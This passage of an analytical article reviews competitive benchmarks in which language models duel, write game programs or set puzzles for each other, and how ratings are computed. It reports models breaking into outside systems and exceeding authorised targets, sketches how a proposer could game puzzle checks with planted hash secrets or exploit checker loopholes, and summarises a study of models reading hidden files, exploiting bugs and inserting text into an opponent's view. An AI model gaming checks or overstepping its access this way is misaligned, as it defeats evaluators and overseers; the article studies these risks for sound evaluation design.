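| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

The top two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are almost level overall but differ widely in individual arenas. Their ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would beat GPT-5 in about 93% of Core War tournaments but lose to it in about 88% of poker tournaments. Either model could have been the clear winner if the arenas had been different.

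Winning programs did not always come from good engineering. The model o3 came third even though almost 80% of its rounds contained edits with no basis in anything it had read or tested, and it checked its changes in only about one round in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used most of them again, which would annoy a human colleague but did not lower its score. Yang and colleagues needed a judge to detect the baseless edits and missing checks, so they had GPT-5 read the models' working and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 cases.

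They also conclude that models adapt badly after a setback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but fewer than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a loss is also a sign of a strong opponent. Suppose a model never changes its program and wins 90% of rounds against three quarters of its opponents and 10% against the rest. It would win 70% of rounds overall and 30% of those after a loss, which is close to Claude's record. A fairer test would compare win rates after a win and after a loss against the same opponent in the same arena.

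### How do the models' programs compare with human ones?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win any rounds against a program written by a human expert. For a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues built a ladder of 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble (an arena for battling robots) and another of 264 for Core War. A model plays seven rounds against each opponent and moves up only if it wins most of them, including the last.

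No model reached the top of either ladder, but how far they climbed is less clear because the published ranks are ambiguous. The paper calls GPT-5 mini's rank of 57th out of 58 the best result on the RobotRumble ladder. That would put the model near the top, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap the paper describes between models and people. The results make more sense, and agree better with the models' ratings against one another, if rank 1 is the strongest program. On that reading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 climbed furthest in RobotRumble, getting past 16 of the 58 programs, and GPT-5 climbed furthest in Core War, getting past 64 of the 264.

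Those models date from 2025. *StarSkirmish Bench*, which McPheeters (2026) published in September, tests much newer ones on StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and destroy each other's bases. Each model has one hour to write a C++ program that plays the game. The model can run practice matches and read summaries of them.

Ten models wrote five programs each. These 50 programs played in a tournament with nine competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs. Every pair of programs played six times, twice on each of three maps. McPheeters averages the ratings of each model's five programs so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the model's place.

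The final score compares the model with the twelve programs its rivals did not write. If G is the average chance of beating those twelve, then

score = 100 × (G − G of the weakest demonstration program) / (G of the strongest human-written program − G of the weakest demonstration program).

Suppose the weakest demonstration program would win 10% of its games against the twelve on average, and the strongest human-written program, Stardust, would win 90%. A model whose programs would win 50% then scores 100 × (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50. A score of 100 means the model's programs would win as often as Stardust. This score is easier to interpret than a rating that only compares models with one another, because all the models in a contest might be bad.

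GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first, and McPheeters puts them and GPT-6 Sol clearly ahead of the other seven. The practice opponents seem to be the same twelve programs used for scoring, so a model could tune its program to beat those twelve without writing one that plays StarCraft well in general. The one-hour limit counts real time, so a faster model can fit in more practice than an equally capable slow one.

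### Attack and defence

Computer security suits this kind of contest because a successful attack proves that the program has a flaw. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held such a contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas in 2016. Seven automatic systems received programs with hidden flaws. Without human help, each had to keep its own copies running, repair them, and attack the copies belonging to the other six. To score an attack, a system submitted an input that seized control of the program or made it leak secret data, and the organisers' computers ran the input to check that it worked.

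For each program in each round, a team's score was

availability × security × evaluation.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether the team's copy still did its job at a reasonable speed. The security score was 2 if no rival broke the team's copy and 1 if any did. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of rivals whose copies the team broke.

A team whose copy runs at 90% availability and stays unbroken, and which breaks the copies of three of its six rivals, scores 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.7. If one rival had broken the team's copy, the score would have been 1.35. Because the factors are multiplied, a team that makes its program perfectly safe by switching it off scores nothing, however well it attacks.

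Repairing a program also took it out of service for the round in which its team replaced it. Suppose a copy that otherwise runs perfectly earns 1 point per round because a rival keeps breaking it, and a repaired copy would earn 1.8. After two rounds, the team would have 1.8 points if it made the repair and 2 if it did nothing. After three rounds, it would have 3.6 points with the repair and 3 without it. Teams therefore had to judge whether an attack was likely to continue, and a needless repair only lost them points. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the final.

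It's harder to score an attack on a language model. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025, five university teams built AI coding assistants and five others tried to make those assistants write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Defending teams also had to keep their assistants useful for legitimate requests, since an assistant could otherwise stay safe by refusing everything. This requirement plays the same role as availability in DARPA's formula. A team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defenders' prize and one from Purdue University won the attackers'. Software can detect some insecure code, but whether an explanation gives a criminal real help is a matter of opinion, so a judge still has to do part of the scoring.

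Any such contest between today's agents needs strict isolation. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity tests describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

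### Does a win in one game predict a win in another?

Three models appear in both the Game Arena chess ratings and CodeClash.

| Model | Game Arena chess | CodeClash overall |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1009 | 1343 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 1200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 1389 |

The two scales have different zero points, but the gaps within each column are comparable. In chess, o3 would be expected to take about 99% of the points against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while in CodeClash, Claude would be expected to win about 57% of tournaments against o3. Three models are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that a huge lead in chess doesn't always carry over to writing programs that compete.

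Several of these contests include poker, but in different forms. In Game Arena, models decide every bet themselves after reading the history of the match. In CodeClash, they write a program in advance that does the betting, so a model that is good at poker but bad at coding would do badly. There is no reason to expect the same model to win both.

### The software around the model

A model needs other software, often called a harness, to show it the state of the game, pass on its moves and give it tools. A model may lose because the harness is flawed or poorly suited to that particular model.

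Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing their deliberately minimal harness with one that offered more tools. Three models' ranks on the two ladders of human-written programs changed by at most two places. This is good evidence that the minimal harness was not holding those models back, since most of their failures came from misreading logs and submitting untested code, which better tools don't prevent.

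The results of LLM Skirmish, another contest in which models write scripts for a strategy game, were less reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro did well in the first round with simple strategies, then did worse in later rounds. It had filled its working memory with the results of earlier rounds more aggressively than any of the other four models, and the organisers suspect that this damaged its play. They couldn't tell whether the model had planned badly or their harness suited it unusually poorly. They could find out by running the same model in a second harness, as Yang and colleagues did.

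### Does a cooperative model lose points?

A model that looks for allies may be at a disadvantage when only one player can win. Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, had eleven models play 30 games of a simulated fight to the last survivor. The models saw letters instead of each other's names and could keep notes between games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly proposed alliances and told other players where it was. It won five games, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 13.

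Liang concludes from this that the best player of such a game is not the model most people would want in their workplace. That may be right, but the result is weak evidence that friendliness made Claude win less often. If all eleven players were equally good, each would win 2.7 games on average and have about a 13% chance of winning five or more. Claude therefore did at least as well as an average player, and only Grok's total is too high to explain by luck. GPT-5.4 killed the most opponents, 38, but won only twice, so aggression didn't guarantee success. A direct test would be to have Claude play the same game with an instruction to make no alliances and see whether it won more often.

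Some games reward cooperation. Game Arena's Bargaining is not zero-sum, so two models can make a deal that benefits both. But the combined leaderboard reduces every game to a win, a loss or a draw for each pair, so such a deal can't count as a win for both models. In the two team games, a model cooperates only with a copy of itself. A model could therefore be excellent at cooperating with other models and gain almost nothing from it in the overall ranking.

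## How do wins and losses become a ranking?

The simplest ranking counts wins, but it favors models that happened to face weak opponents. The Token Games, MathDuels and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking correct for this with versions of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts wins from differences in strength. The Elo ratings used in chess are one scale for expressing these strengths.

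### From wins to Elo ratings

If models A and B have Elo ratings E_A and E_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

If A and its opponent have equal ratings, A should win 50% of the time. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 = 64% of the time. With a 400-point lead, A should win 1/1.1 = 91% of the time.

Henniger and Poesia fit all 18 ratings at once by finding the values that make the actual results most probable. They count a draw as half a win for each side. If a pool had only two models, A and B, and A won six of their ten duels and drew the other four, A would count as having eight wins, and the best fit would rate it 241 points above B.

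With more models, the best fit makes each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. Ratings also assume that leads add up. If A beats B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, and B beats C equally often, the ratings predict that A beats C 76% of the time. If A actually beats C only 64% of the time, no set of ratings can match all three results.

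### Solvers against problems

In MathDuels, each problem goes to all the other models, so Xu and colleagues treat every attempt as a match between a solver and a problem. This is the Rasch model, which applies the same mathematics to a solver's ability s and a problem's difficulty d:

P(solver succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

A solver has a 50% chance of success when s equals d, 73% when s is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. One unit is about 174 Elo points.

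Xu and colleagues write that solving a hard problem reveals more about a solver than solving an easy one. But under this formula, two solvers that attempt the same problems and solve the same number get the same rating, whichever ones they solved. Because no model attempts its own problems, a model that writes very hard ones faces a slightly easier set than its rivals do, and the formula does correct for this.

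If every system solves a problem, the best fit would rate that problem as infinitely easy. Xu and colleagues prevent this with a mild penalty on extreme difficulty estimates. The penalty therefore largely determines how easy these problems are rated, which affects their proposers' ratings.

A proposer's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, after the cap for wrong answers. Proposers with the same rating can therefore write very different mixes of problems. Suppose one writes 30 problems of difficulty 1400, and another writes 15 of difficulty 900 and 15 of difficulty 1900. Both are rated 1400, but a solver rated 1800 would fail about 9% of the first set and 32% of the second.

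The overall rating, or composite, gives the two roles equal weight, as in these examples:

| Model | Solver rating | Proposer rating | Composite | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 12 |

All three ran at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 is the better solver, but Gemini's lead as a proposer is larger. GPT-5.4 would come first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. The results don't show which weight is right, so first place depends on how much the designers think proposing should count. Even with equal weights, solving affects the overall order more, because solver ratings span about 1,000 points and proposer ratings about 600.

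The Token Games has no explicit weights, but its scoring rule has a similar effect in the other direction. A rating based on proposing alone puts the 18 models in the same order as the overall rating, except for two swaps between neighbours.

### Splitting a question's difficulty in two

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, at most seven models answer each question, which is too few to measure its difficulty well. Marro and colleagues therefore split the difficulty into the proposer's usual strength, α, and the question's own departure from it, δ. If β is the solver's strength, then

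P(solver wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ))).

If β is 2 and α is 0.5, the solver should win 82% of rounds on a typical question from this proposer (δ = 0). Its chance falls to 62% on an unusually hard question (δ = 1) and rises to 92% on an unusually easy one (δ = −1).

The fit assumes that α, β and δ all cluster around zero. A question with little evidence therefore gets a difficulty close to its proposer's usual level. The penalty in MathDuels instead pulls every problem towards the same point, regardless of its proposer. The assumption matters most for proposers with few valid questions, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has eight.

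Marro and colleagues tested the model by fitting it on four fifths of the questions and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every question. The model was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver wins. This is a good result, although many rounds are easy to predict because the pool ranges from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2.

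The strength α also covers finding errors, because an answer can survive either because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error. If critics had a separate score, an easy question should lower the question-setting score and raise the solver score, while a missed error should lower only the critic score.

The algebra also gives no way to separate a model's question-setting score from its critic score. The model that writes a question also criticises the answers, so the two scores would always appear as a sum. Adding 1 to its question-setting score and subtracting 1 from its critic score would leave every prediction unchanged. The two could be separated if several models independently criticised the same answer, but that would produce many more disputes to settle.

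Marro and colleagues also scored each model separately as a solver and as a proposer instead of merging the two into one score. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean identical orders). Llama 4 Maverick ranks clearly higher as a solver than as a proposer, while GPT-4o ranks clearly higher as a proposer. The correlation is only a rough estimate because it is based on eight models, but these two cases are enough to show that a merged score would lose information.

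### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose each of these wins happens 90% of the time. Every model then wins 90% of its matches against one rival and 10% against the other, or 50% overall. Because the totals are equal, the fitted ratings are equal too, and they predict a 50% chance of winning for each model in every match, even though one model in each pairing wins 90% of the time.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real case among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network that evaluates positions, another version that relied on a network that proposes moves, and Zen. The Elo ratings come from a fit to eight Go programs.

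| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (positions) against AlphaGo (moves) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (moves) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (positions) | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected this by giving each program two extra numbers that describe how its style fares against other styles. The corrected predictions were 72%, 98% and 55%. But each program now has three numbers instead of one, so there is no longer a simple ranking.

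Cycles can also arise when a leaderboard pools several games, even if each game has a clear ranking. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C at chess, B, C, A at poker and C, A, B at Core War. A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Condorcet described this paradox in voting, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why language models' stated preferences sometimes form cycles.

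### What happens if a copy joins

Now add an exact copy of B to the 90% cycle. The two copies beat each other half the time.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against B's copy | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| B | 10% | – | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| B's copy | 10% | 50% | – | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | – | 37% |

A now leads and C is last, though no model has changed, because A plays the opponent it beats most often twice. Elo ratings do no better. The best fit puts A about 72 points above B and 144 above C, which implies that A will beat C 70% of the time, but A actually beats C only 10% of the time.

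Few benchmarks include exact copies of a model, but many include close variants. The Token Games includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at two effort settings each, and MathDuels does the same with several models. Whoever chooses the entrants influences the ranking, even if unintentionally.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. Imagine two managers who each send a model into a match, picking it at random with probabilities they set. The probabilities form a Nash equilibrium when neither manager can do better by changing only their own. Each model's rating is its average result against opponents drawn with the equilibrium probabilities, instead of against the whole pool.

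In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium mix picks A, B and C a third of the time each. After B's copy joins, A and C keep their shares, and B and its copy split the remaining third. Each model still averages 50% against the mix, so all four tie and the copy makes no difference.

The method has two drawbacks. If one model beats all the others, the mix consists of that model alone, and every other model's rating depends only on how it does against that one. A model's rating can also jump when results between two other models shift slightly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, there is a cycle and all three tie for first. If A has the slightest edge over C, A ranks first alone and B drops to the rating of a model that wins 18% of its matches.

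Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the organiser. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises this in tests made up of many tasks, where Nash averaging may judge models on only a few tasks and the organiser cannot make important tasks count for more. The paper recommends treating the ranking as an election, with voting methods that ignore copies of a model but still count repeated tasks. However, voting methods use only the order of the results, not the margins.

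Nash averaging also works only for two-sided, zero-sum games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to three players so that the choice of prompt could be part of the game:

- The king picks a model and gains when its answer is better than the rebel's.
- The rebel picks a model and gains when the king loses, but gets the worst possible payoff for picking the same model as the king.
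- The prompt player picks a prompt and gains when it separates the two answers, whichever is better.

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A model's equilibrium rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to that model. The best models score 0, and the rest have negative scores.

A game like this can have many equilibria, and each may give different ratings. Liu and colleagues choose one by starting from an even spread over the options and tracing a path from there to an equilibrium. The starting spread has to avoid giving extra weight to copies. With one prompt of type A and nine identical prompts of type B, an ordinary even spread would put 90% of the weight on type B, whereas theirs puts 50% on each type.

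Liu and colleagues tested the equilibrium ratings on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging every pair of answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies its Elo rank had fallen well below first, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500 copies. This is convincing evidence that the ratings resist copied prompts, but it gives little evidence of which model was best because, as Liu and colleagues also warn, the top-ranked model was the judge. Their guarantee covers only exact copies, although near copies disturbed the ratings only gradually.

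Filling the table of results took about 544,000 judgements in this test, with eight for each pair of models on each prompt. The computation can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but Liu and colleagues expect trouble beyond that.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose a single equilibrium. Its method lets the players coordinate their choices, which turns the search into a series of linear programming problems that computers solve efficiently. The resulting ratings are unique, don't change when copies are added, and work for any number of players. But coordination can produce ties, as it did among the top three in the test on 17 models when Liu and colleagues used their own version with coordinated choices.

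Whether repeated prompts should count depends on where they come from. If a thousand users ask for help with spreadsheets, the repetition reflects what people need, and a rating that ignores it discards useful information. In a contest, repetition mostly reflects the habits of the proposers, such as GPT-5.5's tendency to write cryptography problems, so the case for ignoring it is stronger. Such a rating would be fairly easy to try on MathDuels, since nearly every model has already attempted every problem. In The Token Games, only the opponent attempts a puzzle during a duel, so results for most pairs of model and puzzle would be missing.

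A simpler precaution is to publish the win rate for every pair of models beside the fitted predictions. Large gaps between the two would reveal a cycle and show readers which rankings to distrust.

### Would the ranking come out the same again?

Henniger and Poesia ran each ordered pairing three times, which amounts to three separate tournaments. The result was the same every time in 61% of the pairings, while in 17.6% each model won at least once. In the rest, some duels were draws and the same model won the others.

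Despite these reversals, the three rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between any two. Each model plays 34 duels in one repetition, so much of the luck averages out. Easy comparisons also raise the agreement, since GPT-4o finishes near the bottom every time. Results were least stable for closely matched models in the middle. GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20 each had reversals in about a third of their pairings.

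Henniger and Poesia estimated the uncertainty in the ratings with a bootstrap, which refits the ratings many times, each time on results drawn at random from those already collected, with repeats allowed. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stayed first and second in 97% of these trials, but the same three models made up the top three in only 61%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are third, fourth and fifth, with ratings of 1337, 1311 and 1280. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of roughly 100 points, so the order of the three models could easily be different in another tournament.

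Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the best and worst place each model could plausibly occupy in MathDuels. Across the 19 models, those two places are 5.05 apart on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be first or second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be anywhere from fourth to 12th. These ranges are cautious because they assume that all the other models' errors fall in the least favourable direction, and more problems per model would narrow them. They can't be compared directly with the 0.95 from The Token Games, which measures how well whole rankings agree.

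Repeating a tournament reduces only the effect of luck on the ranking. All three tournaments in The Token Games used the same models, instructions and penalty for invalid puzzles, so any bias from those choices would affect all three rankings.

### Ratings depend on the pool

Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. The organisers therefore have to choose a reference point for the scale. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1000 because its name comes first alphabetically. Xu and colleagues set Grok 4.1 Fast's solver rating to 1500. Marro and colleagues make the solvers' strengths average zero, so if a very strong model joined their pool, the others' strengths would fall even if none of them had got worse.

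Ratings alone cannot show absolute progress. Suppose every company replaces its model with a new one that beats it 91% of the time, and the new models fare against each other just as the old ones did. A tournament among the new models would produce exactly the old ratings. If one old model stays in the pool as a fixed anchor, its replacement will rate 400 points above it, making the improvement visible.

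An anchor has to stay available in the same version, and it has to win sometimes. A model 800 points behind should win about one match in 100, so a few dozen matches may not show whether the gap is 800 points or 1,200. GPT-4o already has this problem in The Token Games, where its rating of 135 has a 95% interval from −116 to 138. A chain of anchors, each somewhat stronger than the last, keeps each gap small enough to measure. But summing the gaps assumes that leads add up, which cycles violate. The human-written programs in StarSkirmish Bench can serve as anchors too.

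Archived problems can also provide a fixed reference for comparison. Henniger and Poesia measured the puzzles' difficulty with three fixed solvers, which solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles, 34% of GPT-5.5's and 23% of GPT-5.4's. The same three solvers could attempt a future proposer's puzzles, and the result would be comparable with these figures regardless of who else was competing. Ranking the 18 proposers by the fixed solvers' results also gave almost the same order as the original opponents' results, with a correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that a proposer's success did not depend on the particular opponents it met.

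The archive can also measure new solvers. If a 2027 model solves 80% of the GPT-5.4 puzzles of which the fixed solvers solved 23%, it is better at those puzzles in an absolute sense. But an archive is a fixed test, so it risks saturation and contamination. An organiser could keep part of the archive secret and use it only to compare one year's pool with the next, while the live contest supplies new problems.

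## Can a model win without the skill being tested?

Suppose a proposer in The Token Games could run code. It could pick 20 letters at random, compute their SHA-256 hash and submit this puzzle:

```
import hashlib

def mystery(x):
    return hashlib.sha256(x.encode()).hexdigest() == "<64-character code>"
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character code, and solving the puzzle means finding a text that produces this particular code. The proposer's 20 letters produce it, so the puzzle is valid, but no opponent could find them.

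A model that planted a secret in each of its seven puzzles would score seven points and could not lose the duel, because its opponent also sets only seven puzzles. Even GPT-4o, which came last of the 18 models, could guarantee at least a draw with the leader, GPT-5.4. If every model did this, every duel would end 7–7 and all the ratings would be equal. This would not break the printed rules, under which proposers should make their puzzles as hard as they can.

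### Why the validity check accepts a planted secret

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cubing is easy to reverse, because a guess that is too small gives a cube that is too small, so a solver can home in on the answer. With SHA-256, changing one letter of the text changes the whole code unpredictably, so a wrong guess gives no clue about what to try next. The best available method is to try candidates one by one, as *On Replacing Cryptopuzzles with Useful Computation in Blockchain Proof-of-Work Protocols* (2024) explains for the hash puzzles in Bitcoin. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 lower-case letters, so a computer that tested a trillion per second would need about 600 million years to try them all. Setting and checking such a puzzle takes almost no work, according to the survey *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles*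 (2019).

Bitcoin keeps its puzzles solvable by accepting any code below a threshold, set so that somebody on the network succeeds about every ten minutes. Success depends on computing power and luck, so these puzzles would be a poor test of reasoning too.

The validity check confirms that the proposer has an answer, but not how it got one. Starting from the answer is legitimate, and crossword setters often do it. It becomes a trick only when the solver has no way to work out the answer from the puzzle, which the checker can't measure.

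The other contests have the same gap. In MathDuels, a proposer could ask for the 30-digit number with a given hash. The problem effectively has a single answer, and every solver would fail to find it. If the verifier model upheld the proposer's answer, the problem would count as extremely difficult. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, critics could not fault the same question, because it is neither ambiguous nor contradictory and anyone with a computer can confirm the answer. Marro and colleagues worry that their contest could encourage models optimised to write adversarial questions, so they require proposers to answer their own questions, but a proposer can meet that requirement by choosing the number first and then computing its hash.

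### How close do the duels come?

The printed instructions for The Token Games offer proposers no code tool. Without one, a model would have to work through SHA-256's 64 rounds in its reasoning to compute a new hash, and a single mistake would make the puzzle invalid. The model could still use a hash it remembers or write a simpler function of its own.

About half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and about half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. This looks suspicious, but the topic labels that Henniger and Poesia used don't show whether a solver could reverse the function. Each model's later attempts to solve its own valid puzzles without its notes are a better test. A model that had planted a random secret should fail, because nothing in the puzzle would help it recover the secret.

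| Proposer | Valid puzzles that beat the opponent | Solved by the proposer in a fresh attempt | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 332 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 254 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 195 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 131 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 133 | 78 | 55 |

GPT-5.5 solved 93% of its winning puzzles again, so its cryptography puzzles can't have relied mainly on planted secrets. GPT-5.4 had 99 unsolved puzzles out of 670 valid ones, so planted secrets are harder to rule out in its case.

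Henniger and Poesia think these puzzles were probably just very hard. Across all proposers, the opponent or the proposer solved 95% of valid puzzles, and they say the rest are concentrated among the strongest proposers' hardest puzzles. Their explanation is reasonable, but planted secrets could produce the same pattern, because a strong model is more likely to compute a complicated function correctly. The pattern is also uneven. GPT-5.5 was the second-best proposer, yet only 3% of its valid puzzles went unsolved, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 mini.

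The 99 puzzles make little difference to which model was the best proposer. Without them, GPT-5.4 would still have 332 winning puzzles, more than GPT-5.5's total.

Henniger and Poesia have published all the duels, so anyone can examine the 99. A puzzle that applies a secure hash to an arbitrary text, with no clue to the text, is a planted secret. For less obvious cases, a strong solver with code tools and plenty of time could make another attempt. A solution would show that the puzzle was fair, but another failure would not show whether it was. The best evidence would then be the proposer's own explanation, which the instructions ask for with every puzzle. If the puzzle is merely hard, some method should lead from the code to the answer.

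MathDuels is mildly reassuring about proposers that can run code. Solvers with code tools got 21.1% of the four strongest proposers' problems wrong when those proposers couldn't run code, and 21.8% when they could. Widespread planting would have raised the error rate sharply. But nobody had trained these models to win, and they were told to write problems in particular areas of mathematics.

### Remembering the answer

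Some puzzles depend on one piece of knowledge and are practically planted secrets for a solver that lacks it. GPT-5.5 set one based on the first block of Bitcoin transactions, without naming the block. The missing number had more than four billion possible values, but Claude Opus 4.7 remembered it.

GPT-5.5 also asked for a whole number whose prime factors encode a 24-letter text. For example, the number has 99 factors of 2, and 99 is the computer code for "c". Shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet gives a password, which the puzzle checks with a slow hash function. Several steps take reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the puzzle by recognising a published test case for the hash function, so the decisive step is recall.

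Henniger and Poesia consider relying on memorised facts a poor strategy, because an opponent may have memorised them too. That is true between models trained on similar material. Against a model trained on less, an obscure fact can still earn a point, but that point is little evidence of reasoning ability.

### Loopholes in the checker

In one puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number that stays the same under an RSA calculation, which raises it to a power and takes a remainder. The intended answer was 233,341,700,023. GPT-5.5 answered 1, since 1 raised to any power is still 1. The answer was fair because the puzzle carelessly failed to exclude 1, but it required none of the mathematics the puzzle was meant to test.

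Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a challenge that relied on how the checker runs code. It asked for Python code, made only of letters, that produces its own text when run. GPT-4o missed the answer, "x", which works only because the checker runs the code with the variable x already set to the submitted answer.

An answer in The Token Games can also be a small program. Claude Opus 4.8 once submitted a formula instead of a number as its sample solution, so the checker did 20 steps of arithmetic. This was harmless and avoided the mistakes that spoiled other models' puzzles. But the formula loaded a Python library, and a checker that allows this has to guard against code that changes the test instead of passing it. None of the 17 example rounds that Henniger and Poesia print involves such an attack.

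A puzzle could also treat the two players differently. If its result depends on the time, for instance, it might accept the proposer's answer and reject the same answer from the solver a minute later. Pure chance would not help the proposer. Suppose a puzzle accepts any answer with probability p. Then v and s, the chances that the proposer's and the solver's answers work, both equal p, and the proposer's expected margin is

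p(1 − p) − (1 − p) = −(1 − p)²,

which is never positive. The penalty for invalid puzzles therefore makes a coin-flip puzzle a losing bet.

Zhao and colleagues reject programs with random output in their self-play training by running each program twice and comparing the results. This catches only some of them, since a program that gives one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass in 82% of cases.

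### Unclear questions and misread answers

Unlike a puzzle written as code, a question in words may have several meanings. The answer to "In how many ways can four people sit at a round table?" is 6 if only their order around the table matters, and 24 if the chairs count as different. A proposer that chooses the less usual reading wins whenever the solver chooses the other and nobody successfully objects. This can also happen by accident. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a sample question written by Llama 4 Maverick concerns a representation of G/Γ, where G is a group and Γ a subgroup. The question assumes that G/Γ is itself a group, which is true only for certain subgroups, but doesn't say that Γ is one of them.

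Marro and colleagues point out that a critic must solve a problem, or nearly solve it, to tell whether it is hard or is instead underspecified or impossible. Critics too weak to solve a question may therefore accept a faulty one. Some of the contradictory answers that survived in their contest may have been correct under different readings of the question.

In MathDuels, a solver could also write its reasoning to influence the verifier model, which reads the reasoning behind each disputed answer. That reasoning could include a direct request to accept the answer. Xu and colleagues compared two verifiers, but they might have missed this effect because the same text could have influenced both. Showing the verifier only the final answers would prevent such influence, but it would also remove arguments that help the verifier find the correct answer.

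Formatting can decide a round too, as when Claude Opus 4.8 lost a point over stray backticks. A proposer could exploit this by choosing answers full of quotation marks and brackets. The checker could strip stray marks, but it might then damage an answer in which every character matters.

### Tampering with the game

A model may try to win by changing the game or looking at information it should not have. Earlier studies of this behaviour mostly covered single tasks, such as chess, and relied on people or models to spot the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games so that a program could record whether a model took them. They tested 12 models in runs of three games each.

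| Opportunity | Players | Average share of runs in which models took it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file containing the answer | One | 12.7% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | One | 34.8% |
| Read the opponent's private instructions | Two | 17.5% |
| Insert text into what the opponent sees | Two | 3.8% |

The averages hide large differences between models. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs, while five models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro inserted text for its opponent in 31.4% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

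In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder, which matters because contests are designed to be difficult. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. In runs of ten games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

These rates show what models do when they have an opportunity, not how often real contests provide one. They may also overstate intent, because merely opening a hidden file counted as cheating, and a model might do that while looking around. Contests in which models only send moves as text offer little to tamper with. The risk is greater where models work with files and run code, as in CodeClash.

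### What do the remedies give up?

The most direct remedy for planted secrets is to make the proposer solve its own puzzle again, without its notes, before the puzzle counts. Khan and colleagues' MathQuiz already does this. In The Token Games, the rule would have removed 115 of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles. At least 16 of those were fair, because opponents solved them. Allowing several attempts per puzzle would remove fewer fair ones, but even one attempt each would increase the number of model calls by about 40%.

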